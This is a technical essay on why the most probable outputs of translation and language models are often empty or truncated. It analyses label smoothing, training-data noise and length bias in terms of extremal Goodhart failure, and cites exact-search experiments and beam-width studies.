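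Garrabrant gives a geometric example of how this can happen. Proxy and goal are correlated and normally distributed, but only points within a large circle are possible. If the correlation is 0.5, both standard deviations are 1 and the circle's radius is 10, the expected goal rises with the proxy until it reaches about 4 at a proxy value of around 8.4. Beyond that, the circle increasingly limits the goal, and at a proxy value of 10 the goal has to be 0, which is no better than the average random draw. Fewer than one draw in 10¹⁶ has a proxy above 8.4, so no realistic sample would reveal the problem, but a search for the highest proxy value would lead directly to the point at 10.

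Text may have a similar boundary. For 30 tokens to have a total log-probability of −14, their average probability has to be about 0.63, so almost every token must be easy to guess from the ones before it. Copying earlier text is an easy way to achieve this. A sentence that tells the reader something new usually contains at least a few words that are hard to guess, so it can't have such a high likelihood. This would explain why likelihood and quality rise together while the model moves away from nonsense, and why they stop rising together once the only way to raise likelihood further is to remove information.

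### How much does the mode's low probability matter?

Eikema and Aziz measured how widely translation models spread their probability. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for every source sentence. On sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they covered at most 9.1% for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali.

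Beam-search outputs were often rare as well. They appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54.3% to 92.2% of held-out sentences, but for only 4.8% to 8.4% of the Sinhala and Nepali test sentences. Earlier work had shown that the mode is often an empty translation. Empty translations appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, and in those cases only 1.2 times on average.

From figures like these, Eikema and Aziz argue that the mode has so little probability that we can regard it as "essentially arbitrary", and they connect this with the typical set. The mode's low probability is a good reason not to judge a whole model by it, but doesn't show that the mode is a bad translation, because every other translation has even less probability. For 87.3% of the test sentences from Sinhala into English, all 1,000 samples were different, so no translation, good or bad, was drawn twice.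 *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is inadequate but focuses on what causes bad modes.

A language model learns by raising the log-probability of real texts. If it wrongly gives a useless output a probability of one in 100,000, this lowers the log-probability of the real texts by only about 0.00001 on average, so training does very little to correct the error. But that output can still be the mode if no single good output is more probable. A model can therefore be very accurate overall and still have a bad mode.

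### Which texts showed that likelihood tracks quality?

The claim that likelihood tracks quality rests on evidence from several kinds of text, none of them much like the outputs of exact search.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) paired grammatical sentences with ungrammatical or questionable ones, and found that larger differences in log-probability went with larger differences in human ratings of grammaticality. In English, the correlation dropped most clearly among pairs whose sentences were less similar in meaning, though the Chinese data didn't clearly show this. A decoder has to compare outputs that differ much more than these pairs, such as an empty output and a full translation. Those two don't express the same message, so we can learn little about which is better from a result about two versions of one message.

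Samples from a model cover a wider range of likelihoods, and they show that the best text lies outside the typical set. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, raters scored plain samples from GPT-2 lower than the output of the usual decoders, which favour more probable tokens. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's training, which heavily penalises a model for giving real text a low probability but does much less to stop it from giving bad text a fairly high one. Raising likelihood above that of the typical set therefore improved the text at first.

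Translation shows the same pattern. Eikema and Aziz scored beam-search outputs and single samples with METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Averaged over all language pairs, beam search scored 29.4 on held-out sentences and 28.6 on the test sets, while the samples scored 25.9 and 22.4. Beam search scored higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other, although it was helped by a tuned beam width and a length adjustment. They also cite a 2018 study by Ott and colleagues in which translation quality, measured by the automatic score BLEU, first rose with likelihood and then fell.

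Likelihood therefore tracks quality somewhat beyond the typical set. This weakens any argument that the mode is bad simply because sampling rarely reaches it, since sampling reaches many good beam-search outputs just as rarely. This pattern is still compatible with extremal Goodhart, because in Garrabrant's example the goal also keeps rising long after the proxy has passed any value we would see in a sample.

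Human writing is much closer to the typical set than to the mode. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often people choose a word that a decoder would have ruled out. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the most probable tokens. When those tokens held about 92% of the probability, 8.8% of the tokens in human text fell outside them, and when they held 96%, 4.7% did. So people choose improbable tokens about as often as the models' probabilities would suggest, although the researchers warn that this match in the averages doesn't prove that the models are accurate.

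Under OPT-2.7B, the human texts had an average log-probability of −2.73 per token. Over 30 tokens that would be about −82, close to the reasonable GPT-2 continuations at −74 and −86 and well below the turn at −58.09. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that a decoder passes the likelihood of normal human writing well before it reaches the mode.

### High likelihood or an unusual kind of text?

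Searching for high-likelihood outputs works well on some tasks, so high likelihood is not harmful in itself. In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) compared likelihood with utility, meaning how well an output does its job, on several tasks. In one of them, closed information extraction, a model reads a passage and lists the facts in it using a fixed set of entities and relations. Most outputs on this task had likelihoods close to that of the correct answer, and more than half were exactly right. They recommend ordinary beam search for such tasks.

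In translation, they found a correlation of −0.56 between the likelihood and the BLEU score of beam-search outputs, and −0.52 for greedy decoding. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law. The figure probably overstates the problem. Their plots measure each output's likelihood relative to that of the reference translation, so an output identical to the reference has a difference of zero and a perfect score. When a search for high likelihood returns a different output, that output will usually have a higher likelihood than the reference. If they calculated the correlation on this relative scale, that pattern alone would make it negative. They also compared the five best candidates for each sentence, and likelihood usually ranked those candidates well where the final translation was good.

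Josifoski and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to distribution shift, because the translation model had learned from a different kind of text. This may be part of the reason, but Eikema and Aziz saw empty translations and rare beam-search outputs even on sentences held out from the training data. Another possible reason is that information extraction has close to one right answer, so the mode can hold a large share of the probability and be a typical output, as heads is for the coin that nearly always lands heads. A translation can take many forms, and the probability is split between them.

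Prompting experiments also count against blaming high likelihood for poor outputs. Josifoski and colleagues tested a 530-billion-parameter model on questions about sports. Adding examples that worked through the reasoning to the prompt raised accuracy from 38.9% to 83% and the average log-likelihood of the outputs from −2.472 to −0.067. Within each kind of prompt, however, the correlation between likelihood and correctness was only about 0.1 or less.

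On two other tasks, likelihood was a bad proxy because the models had not been trained for the quality being judged. Josifoski and colleagues scored the outputs of a model trained to predict internet text by how free they were of toxic language. The correlations between likelihood and this score were between −0.10 and 0.10, so there was no working relation for strong optimisation to break. The same applies to a protein model that they judged by whether its proteins were insoluble, so neither result is evidence for extremal Goodhart.

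Texts with the same likelihood can also differ in quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* paired plain samples with outputs of equal total likelihood from other decoders. Raters clearly preferred the outputs of a decoder that moderately favours probable tokens at each step, though results for the others were less clear. The same total can come from a steady run of fairly predictable words or from one very odd word followed by many obvious ones. Eikema and Aziz cite Cohen and Beck (2019), who found that wide beams often return translations of the second kind, with an unlikely opening and a highly predictable continuation, and that these translations are worse.

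"Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation", which described the likelihood trap, also tested a way to avoid it. Its method, selective sampling, discarded every text with a log-likelihood above −58.09 and favoured the more likely texts among the rest. Raters still ranked it below every other decoder in the study. The single cutoff was too strict for some prompts, which probably explains part of the failure. But the result also suggests that the likelihood of a whole text is a fairly weak guide to quality, even below the point where quality starts to fall as likelihood rises.

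It makes more sense to call an output "outside the region" when it is much more likely than what the model normally writes for that prompt, and when it is more likely because it is a different kind of text. A high log-probability alone isn't enough. If the most probable text of a sensible length turned out to be good, the kind of text would matter more than the excess likelihood.

### How far the comparison with reward models goes

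Gao and colleagues explain extremal failure as a reward model's error outside its training data. If longer answers are always better in the training examples, the model may learn that length is good without limit, and strong optimisation will then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They had seen such answers in other experiments. They also found that answer quality fell less under strong optimisation when the reward model was larger, which they took as a sign that larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

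Some of this carries over to decoding. Empty and repetitive outputs are rare in ordinary text, so a language model has little data from which to learn the right probabilities for them. But a reward model is trained to predict quality, so its highest-scoring answer can be bad only if the score is wrong. Because a language model is trained to predict text instead, its most probable output could be bad even if its predictions were perfect.

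Suppose that 2% of people would answer a question in conversation with "I don't know", while the other 98% would give useful answers in so many different wordings that no single wording is used by more than 0.1% of people. A perfect language model would give "I don't know" a probability of 0.02, at least twenty times that of any useful answer, so a decoder that searches for the most probable output would always return it. More data or a larger model would not fix this, because the model's probabilities are already correct, as is the probability of all heads in the coin example.

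In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the conversation and the coin are changes in regime. The comparison with reward models holds only for model insufficiency, where a model assigns a bad output a higher probability than it has in real text. To tell the two apart, we have to compare the probability a model assigns to a bad output with how often that output occurs in real text.

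## Why is the most probable output often empty, and which kind of extremal failure is that?

The empty translation is a good case for this comparison because it is easy to recognise and to count in a training set, and several groups have measured how often it is the most probable output.

### How exact search finds the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, were the first to count the search errors of neural machine translation (NMT) exactly. Their method first runs an ordinary beam search and takes the score of its best translation as the score to beat. It then searches the tree of possible translations depth first, extending one partial translation as far as it can before backing up to try another. It drops any partial translation that already scores below the best finished one. At every step it tries the end marker first, because finding finished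 translations early raises the score to beat.

In the caption example, a beam search of width two finds "A cat", which scores −1.65. The exact search tries the end marker first and finds the empty caption, whose score of −1.61 becomes the new score to beat. "The" and "A" still score higher, at −0.80 and −1.05, but every second word lowers the score below −1.61. This proves that the empty caption is the mode.

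This works on real models but has no general guarantee of speed. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every possible model. The proof constructs a model whose opening tokens encode a candidate solution to a logic problem. Correct solutions get a higher probability than wrong ones, so anyone who could find the mode could also solve the problem. Translation models are easier to search, but the search is still slow. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that Stahlberg and Byrne's program took about eighteen times as long as beam search on 100 sentences.

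Stahlberg and Byrne compared beam search with exact search on 2,169 English sentences, using a standard English-to-German translation model. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3 BLEU, and exact search scored 2.1. The mode, the model's most probable output, was empty for 51.8% of the sentences and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search at width 10 never returned an empty translation, but it missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences. At width 100, it still missed the mode for 53.6%.

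Models with other designs also had empty modes, for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences. A larger model had them for 25.8%, but it came from a competition entry, so its size may not be the only reason. Yan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on a different English-German test set, where doubling the width of the model's layers reduced empty modes from 64.7% to 44.7%. On Chinese-English, the same change reduced them only from 41.1% to 34.0%. Larger translation models therefore seem to have fewer empty modes, but still many.

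### Empty modes in larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with seven billion parameters by storing less of the model's intermediate work at each point in the tree. They tested a Chinese-English translation model, a small GPT-2 they had trained to write the last sentence of a story, and three versions of Meta's LLaMA-7B. Meta trained the original only to predict text. Other groups then trained it further to follow instructions, producing Alpaca and Guanaco.

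| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | final sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 written instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | the same instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | the same instructions | 7.7% |

The smaller models' non-empty modes were often good, but the LLaMA models also had bad modes that weren't empty. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and plain LLaMA's often repeated the prompt or consisted of fragments of typesetting code. When plain LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

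Yoshida and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor further training seems to solve the problem. Their figures support this only in that bad modes still occur in the larger models. The 57.7% and 70.7% come from different tasks and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Further training clearly reduced empty modes, from 70.7% to 7.7% in Guanaco.

These models date from 2023 or earlier. A search of papers published since mid-2024 found no exact-mode study of a newer model, so the rates may be quite different for current systems.

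### Could the model's probability be wrong?

One explanation is that models overestimate the probability of an empty output. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German training data, so their models were never trained on an empty translation. They then translated 200 test sentences with a beam of width 512, which approximates exact search, and 52.5% of the German-to-English translations were empty.

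On average, the model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −9.41, which is a probability of about one in 12,000. If empty translations were that common, the 4.5 million training pairs would have contained roughly 370 of them. They contained none, so the model's probability was too high.

Shi and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1, while training with the usual smoothing of 0.1 pushes it towards 0.9 and spreads the rest over all the other tokens. This makes each token of a good translation slightly less probable, so longer translations lose more probability overall.

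Their example is a 20-word translation. Without smoothing, correct tokens have an average log-probability of −0.40, so the translation scores about −8.0 and beats the empty one at −8.94. With smoothing, the average falls to −0.51 and the translation scores about −10.2, which loses to the empty one at −9.41. Smoothing also made the empty translation slightly less probable, but the good translation's score fell further. At these averages, the empty output scores higher than translations longer than 22 tokens without smoothing and longer than 18 with it.

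Smoothing can't be the whole cause, because 43% of the German-English outputs were still empty without it. In Yan and colleagues' exact searches on English-German, removing smoothing reduced how often the most probable output was empty from 64.7% to 34.9%. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, counted how often the empty translation was more probable than the beam-search output. This gives an upper limit on how often the empty translation could be the most probable output overall. Across six translation directions, the figure ranged from 4% to 23% without smoothing and from 22% to 54% with it.

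The other cause that Shi and colleagues identify is that every training sentence ends with the same token. The model represents this end marker the same way at every position, but must learn to make it very probable where a translation should stop and very improbable everywhere else. When a translation's length is hard to predict, some of the marker's probability spreads to positions where it never occurred in training, including the first. At that position, the German-English model made the marker almost 4,000 times as probable as the least likely token.

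To test this, Shi and colleagues gave each translation length its own end marker. The log-probability of stopping at the first position fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also stopped smoothing the end markers, which could explain some of the drop. But removing all smoothing had only lowered the rate to 43%, so the separate markers probably account for most of the improvement.

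They also trained English-German models only on pairs whose target length was common for the length of the source. As they made this filter stricter, empty translations fell from 42.5% to 20% and then to 1%. They attribute the drop to more predictable lengths. However, a target of unusual length is often a bad translation or belongs to another sentence, so the filter probably also removed noise.

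If the model's probability is wrong, the failure is model insufficiency, because an error of one in 12,000 hardly matters until a search looks for the most probable output. In fact, Peters and Martins got their best beam-search translations from conventionally trained models with smoothing at 0.1, the setting with the most empty translations. Smoothing also made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but the measure covers only the most probable token at each step, so it doesn't detect errors in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

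### Could the model's probability be right?

As in the "I don't know" example, even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Yoshida and colleagues argue that noise in the training data often causes this. They attribute it to low-entropy distractors, bad outputs that are rare overall but come in so few variants that each one is more probable than any single good output.

Their example has N good outputs, all equally likely, and M bad outputs, also equally likely. A share ε of the training data consists of bad outputs. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M, so a bad output becomes the mode when

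ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

Suppose a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones. The mode is good as long as less than 1/(1 + 2), or one third, of the data is bad. At that threshold, each good translation has a probability of (2/3)/20 and each bad one has (1/3)/10, which are both 1/30.

Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and the same 10 bad outputs. The threshold drops to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output has a probability of 10⁻¹³, far above the 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ of each good abstract. A perfect model would therefore rank a bad output first, even though sampling from it would produce one only once in a trillion draws.

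Noise that takes many forms doesn't have this effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (They give 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) Yet the most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

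Real training data contains harmful distractors. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott and colleagues investigated why wide beams made translations worse. They plotted the likelihood of sampled translations against BLEU and noticed a group with very high likelihood and low BLEU, in which the model had copied the source sentence. They traced the problem to training pairs whose target was a copy of the source. A sentence has many translations but only one exact copy, so a small share of such pairs is enough to make the copy the most probable output.

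A distractor of this kind produces a change in regime. The relation between proxy and goal changes at a value a, which is the log-probability of the most probable good output. Likelihood may be a useful guide to quality below a, but any output above a is bad by definition.

A real task tolerates more noise than the calculation for abstracts suggests, because some good outputs are much more probable than others. Yan and colleagues list the most probable German translations of one English sentence of about a dozen words. The empty translation comes first, with a log probability of −9.04, or about one in 8,400. A reasonable full translation comes second, at −10.13, or about one in 25,000. For this sentence, the empty output would be the mode of a perfect model only if it occurred in more than one in 25,000 cases. That much noise is plausible in data collected from the web.

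### What does the length of the input tell us?

The most probable output is empty more often for longer inputs, even though the empty output itself usually becomes less probable. Yoshida and colleagues found both trends in their translation model. In the LLaMA models, as the reference answers got longer, the probability of an empty output fell or stayed about the same, but the most probable output was empty more often.

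The empty output can become more probable than a good one even as its own probability falls, because the good output's probability falls much faster with length. Suppose a good translation loses 0.4 in log-probability per token, as in Shi and colleagues' example, and the empty translation scores −8 when the good one has ten tokens and 1 less for every ten tokens the good one adds. The good translation scores higher at ten tokens (−4 against −8) and at twenty (−8 against −9), but lower at thirty (−12 against −10). Between ten and thirty tokens, the empty translation's probability falls by 86%, but it ends up about seven times as probable as the good one.

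Yoshida and colleagues take the trend as evidence that longer inputs lead to empty modes because they allow a wider variety of good outputs. But the trend fits model error equally well, because a model that wrongly assigns the empty output a probability of 1 in 12,000 will also have an empty mode once each good output is less probable than that. The trend is evidence against the idea that models have empty modes on long inputs because they assign the empty output more probability as inputs get longer.

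The empty translation becomes less probable as sentences get longer, which may slightly favour model error as the explanation. Random accidents in preparing the data would probably leave blank translations about as often for long sentences as for short ones, so an accurate model would give the empty translation a steady probability. If the probability instead spreads to the start from later positions of the end marker, it should fall as the expected end gets further away. However, accidents could also be less common for long sentences, which would produce the same fall.

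In both explanations, good outputs split the probability so finely that a bad output can rank first with very little probability. The explanations differ only in whether that small probability is accurate. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) emphasises the splitting. It found that uncertainty differs between translation and grammar correction at every sentence length. A sentence usually has few alternative corrections, so the mode should be better for grammar correction under either explanation. Welleck and colleagues describe a related view that combines the two, in which each output has so little probability that small errors determine which one ranks first.

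Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, argues that no existing explanation is complete, and emphasises the difficulty of generalising to unseen contexts. On this view, good modes are possible, but we shouldn't expect them. This seems right for long outputs. If the best good output has a probability of one in a billion, a model must give the empty output an even lower probability to keep it from being the mode. Several million training examples are too few to distinguish a true rate of zero from one in a billion, so whether the empty output is the mode depends on how the model generalises.

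### Which subtype fits the evidence?

Model insufficiency fits the empty translations better, at least where we know what was in the training data. Shi and colleagues' models produced empty translations even though their training data contained none, and using separate end markers almost eliminated these outputs.

Yoshida and colleagues also accept that their story model was wrong. It gave the empty ending a probability of four or five in 10,000, although its training stories were much cleaner than typical translation data. They suggest that the extra training on stories hadn't fully replaced what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end. The same probably applies to the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco, because their extra training always included full responses. Plain LLaMA is harder to judge, because it gave the empty output an average probability of about one in 9,000, and web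 pages may stop that often after text that looks like an instruction.

A change in regime fits the copied sentences better, because the training data contained copies. It probably also fits Alpaca's "no output" placeholder, which the model seems to have learned from its training examples. If so, Alpaca had both kinds of failure, since model error caused its empty modes and its training data caused its placeholder modes.

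Correcting the error about empty outputs might therefore just expose another bad mode. For long texts, a handful of copies or placeholders in a very large training set could be enough to create one. The empty modes in these experiments are mainly evidence of model insufficiency, but a perfect model trained on the same kind of data could still fail through regime change.

Peters and Martins replaced the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities with one called entmax, which, unlike the usual function, can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Without smoothing, the empty translation then scored higher than the beam-search output in under 1% of cases. This suggests that the old models overestimated the probability of an empty translation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model that gives unlikely tokens zero probability might also rule out a blank that really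 does occur once in 10,000 examples.

Yan and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations, by changing the training data as well as the model. The table shows their exact-search results for English-German.

| Training | BLEU with beam search | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 27.2 | 64.7% |
| without label smoothing | 26.8 | 34.9% |
| with back-translated data | 27.4 | 27.3% |
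| with forward-translated data | 28.1 | 0.9% |

Forward translation adds machine translations of the source sentences to the training data, so the model learns partly from another model's output. This nearly eliminated empty modes for English-German but only reduced them from 41.1% to 17.5% for Chinese-English. Machine translations vary less than human ones and probably contain fewer copies and blanks, so both explanations predict an improvement. We can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributes.

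Yan and colleagues also removed pairs in the wrong language or poorly matched, reducing the data from 4.5 million pairs to 3.86 million. They scored each model's ten most probable translations on a scale where 0 means average quality. Filtering raised the score from −60.4 to −45.4, while forward translation had raised it to 43.3. Noise that these filters can catch seems to be a fairly small part of the problem. However, Yan and colleagues didn't report how the filters affected the rate of empty modes, and even a thorough filter could miss enough distractors to matter.

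### An experiment that could separate them

A cleaner experiment would use an artificial source of translations whose true probabilities we know, such as an existing translation model. Researchers would first prevent the model from producing empty translations, then sample a large training set from it and replace a known share ε with blanks. They could set ε to zero, one in a million and one in 10,000, train new models on each version, and use exact search to find the most probable outputs of both the new models and the artificial source.

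If the source's own mode is empty for a sentence, even a perfect model would fail on it, so the failure is a regime change. If only the new model's mode is empty, the failure is model insufficiency. When ε is zero, every empty mode is a case of model insufficiency. Repeating the experiment with sources that differ in how varied their translations are would show how much variety matters, and changing the size of the new models and the use of smoothing would show which errors are easiest to fix. The results might not carry over exactly to human translations, which may vary in ways that the artificial source doesn't.

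An easier check would count the blanks, copies and placeholders in a real training set and compare the totals with the probabilities the model gives them. This would show whether the model overestimates them on average, but not whether it does so for a particular sentence. Ott and colleagues could compare probabilities for single sentences because some had hundreds of human translations. One had 798 translations, 36 of them distinct, and the model matched their frequencies rather well. But even 798 translations are far too few to measure the frequency of an output that occurs once in 10,000.

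## Is length bias a failure at the extreme or a missing variable?

As the beam widens, the search returns shorter translations, which become too short well before they become empty. The empty translation is the extreme case of this tendency, which suggests an alternative to the extremal explanation. Perhaps likelihood always mixes quality with length, and searching for high likelihood does harm only because it favors short translations.

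### Why a sum of log-probabilities favours short texts

Every token adds a negative number to the score. A ten-token translation that averages −0.5 per token scores −5, while a twenty-token translation that averages −0.4 scores −8. The shorter one is about twenty times as probable, although its tokens are less probable on average (0.61, against 0.67). The longer one would need to average −0.25 per token, or a probability of 0.78, to match the shorter one's score.

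Summing token log probabilities is correct, because there are so many long texts that each one must have a low probability. Suppose a model gives 10 short translations a natural log probability of −5 each and 1,000 longer ones −8 each. The short ones have 6.7% of the total probability and the long ones 33.5%, so sampling returns a long one five times as often, while exact search returns a short one. A model can therefore get the distribution of lengths right and still have a most probable output that is too short.

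### How translations shrink as the beam widens

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width for eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and wider beams almost always gave worse translations, mainly because they were shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that quality commonly falls at widths above 5. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports a best width of 10 on one test set and describes relying on a narrow beam to hide the model's error as "fighting fire with fire".

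Murray and Chiang (2018) measured the shortening in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. The table gives their results for Russian–English. The length ratio is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference translation. The last column gives the results after they added a fixed reward for each word to the score.

| Beam width | BLEU | Length ratio | BLEU with a word reward |
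|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 | 26.6 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 |

The translations were already 10% too short at a beam width of 10, and they got steadily shorter as the width increased to 150. At a width of 1,000, 37.3% of them were empty. With the word reward, the decline almost entirely disappeared.

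When a translation is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies its measure of matching words by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − 1/r), where r is the translation's length divided by the reference's. The penalty is about 0.90 at width 10 and 0.79 at width 150. Dividing it out leaves a score of 27.8 at width 10 and 28.4 at width 150, so the words the wider search produced matched the reference at least as well. The same calculation gives a similar result for Murray and Chiang's other three language pairs. Missing words therefore account for the fall in BLEU, though this doesn't make the shorter translations better, since a translation can match more closely by leaving out the difficult parts.

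English–French is an exception. Its translations were slightly too long at width 10, with a length ratio of 1.03. As the beam widened to 100, the ratio fell to 1.00 and BLEU rose from 25.8 to 26.1. BLEU fell only once the ratio dropped below 1, and was 24.3 at width 200. Widening the beam shortened the translations throughout, which helped until they reached the right length.

A narrow beam limits the damage from length bias because it compares a finished short output with unfinished ones of the same length. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so any beam narrower than 622 discarded it. By the third step, the correct translation already had a lower score than the empty one, but the empty one was no longer a candidate.

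### What training contributes

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, noticed the bias in a system that suggested chat replies, even after training on billions of examples. They blame a mismatch between what training compares and what decoding compares. Take a correct reply of many tokens and a wrong reply of one token. The difference between their log-probabilities is

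m_L + m_R

where m_L compares the two replies at the first token and m_R is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct reply's remaining tokens. Decoding needs this total to be positive. Training mainly separates the two replies through m_L, and gains little from raising it further once it is above zero. But m_R is always negative, and it gets more negative with every token.

For example, suppose a model gives the first token of the correct reply a probability of 0.9, a wrong one-token reply 0.1, and each later token of the correct reply 0.8. After ten more tokens, the correct reply has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.097, which is lower than the wrong reply's 0.1. This happens even though the correct reply was nine times as likely at the first token, the only step where the two replies were direct alternatives.

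Sountsov and Sarawagi demonstrated this on artificial sequences. The most probable long sequence had a true probability of 0.54, whatever its length, and the one-token sequence had 0.40. With regularisation (a common training penalty on large parameters), their model ranked the one-token sequence first whenever the long one had more than two tokens, so the model's probabilities were wrong. They add that m_R is also more negative when a question has many good answers, as "How are you?" does. That part of the bias would remain in a perfect model, so length bias can come from either of the causes that produce empty modes.

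In tests on Reddit comments and film subtitles, over 98% of the wrong predictions had a higher likelihood than the correct message, so search errors rarely caused the mistakes. Wider beams helped with short messages, but for messages of more than four tokens, accuracy fell at any width above 1 on Reddit and above 5 on subtitles.

Murray and Chiang trace the problem to label bias, which arises because a model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one. If the model overestimates the probability of an output's beginning, later tokens can't correct the excess. In their example, a word-by-word translator has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reads the French word for helicopter. Suppose it gives "a" 0.6 and "an" 0.4. "A" can continue with "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", which get 0.2 each if they are equally likely, but "an" can only continue with "autogyro", so "an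 autogyro" is the most probable translation at 0.4.

The end marker is the extreme case because nothing can follow it. The probability the model gives the marker at the first step is therefore the probability of the whole empty translation. If the log-probability of the empty translation is −10.1, a good translation must have a total log-probability above −10.1 to be the mode, however long it needs to be.

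Murray and Chiang expected label bias to be worse in models with less training data, but their results are mixed. When the beam width increased from 10 to 150, the uncorrected Russian–English model lost 2.4 BLEU with all its training data, 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a tenth.

### The objection: likelihood works once the length is fixed

The evidence from translation mostly suggests that the most probable text of a given length is not bad, whereas it would be if extreme likelihood were harmful in itself.

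Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact searches restricted to translations of a set length. When each translation had to match the length of the output from a beam of width 10, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as the beam. When it had to match the length of the reference translation, exact search scored 37.9. With no length constraint, it scored 27.2 on the same sentences, with a length ratio of 0.74. BLEU's penalty for that ratio would by itself reduce a score of 37.0 to about 26, so brevity explains the entire loss.

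Yoshida and colleagues found and examined length-conditional modes, the most probable outputs of a given length, for their Chinese-English translation model and their story model. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's mode was empty, but its most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all the modes were fluent and relevant when the length was sufficient. All 30 randomly chosen story endings were grammatical and fitted the story. Some translations were still faulty. One broke off after "when we", and another reached 12 tokens by adding a hash sign at each end.

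Exact search was too slow beyond 12 tokens, so they used beam search for longer translations and fixed the output at five lengths between 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference length. At the reference length, widening the beam from 5 to 20 raised BLEU from 17.3 to 17.8 and BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, from 63.9 to 64.9. Both scores rose at the other four lengths too, and also with a simpler method that blocks the end marker until the output is long enough. So a stronger search improved the translations when it couldn't shorten them, although a beam of 20 is still far from exact search.

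### What kind of Goodhart failure is a missing variable?

Manheim and Garrabrant call an overlooked variable like length an ignored additional cause. The type of failure depends on how the variable's effect on the score is distributed, and length fits different types over different ranges.

Among complete translations of slightly different lengths, the effect of length behaves like extra noise. At −0.4 per token, an 18-token translation has an advantage of 1.6 over a 22-token one, and this advantage is unrelated to quality. A search that selects for it is partly selecting for noise, which makes regressional Goodhart worse. But noise independent of quality can't make selection worse than random sampling, so it can't explain translations that lose half their content.

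Once a search starts to drop content, length is no longer independent of quality. Its effect isn't distributed like ordinary noise either, because a stronger search keeps shortening the output until it is empty. This makes the failure extremal rather than regressional. The English–French results look like a change in regime, because shortening improved the translations until they reached the right length and harmed them after that.

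The extremal explanation therefore still applies despite the objection, at least for severely truncated outputs, but the extreme that causes the harm is unusual length rather than very high likelihood. A very high likelihood does little damage in a translation of normal length.

### Does correcting for length solve the problem?

Length normalisation divides a text's total log-probability by its number of tokens. In the opening example, the scores become −0.5 and −0.4, so the longer translation scores higher. Stahlberg and Byrne adapted exact search to this score by finding the best translation of each length and comparing their per-token averages.

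| Search | BLEU without normalisation | BLEU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation doesn't fix the underlying problem, because normalised exact search still scores below the best beam search, 36.4 against 37.0 BLEU. This is weak evidence against the missing-variable view, since normalisation also lowered the width-10 beam's score by 0.7 BLEU, and switching from the normalised beam to exact search made no real difference. The loss seems to come from normalisation, which made translations about 3% too long, rather than from the stronger search.

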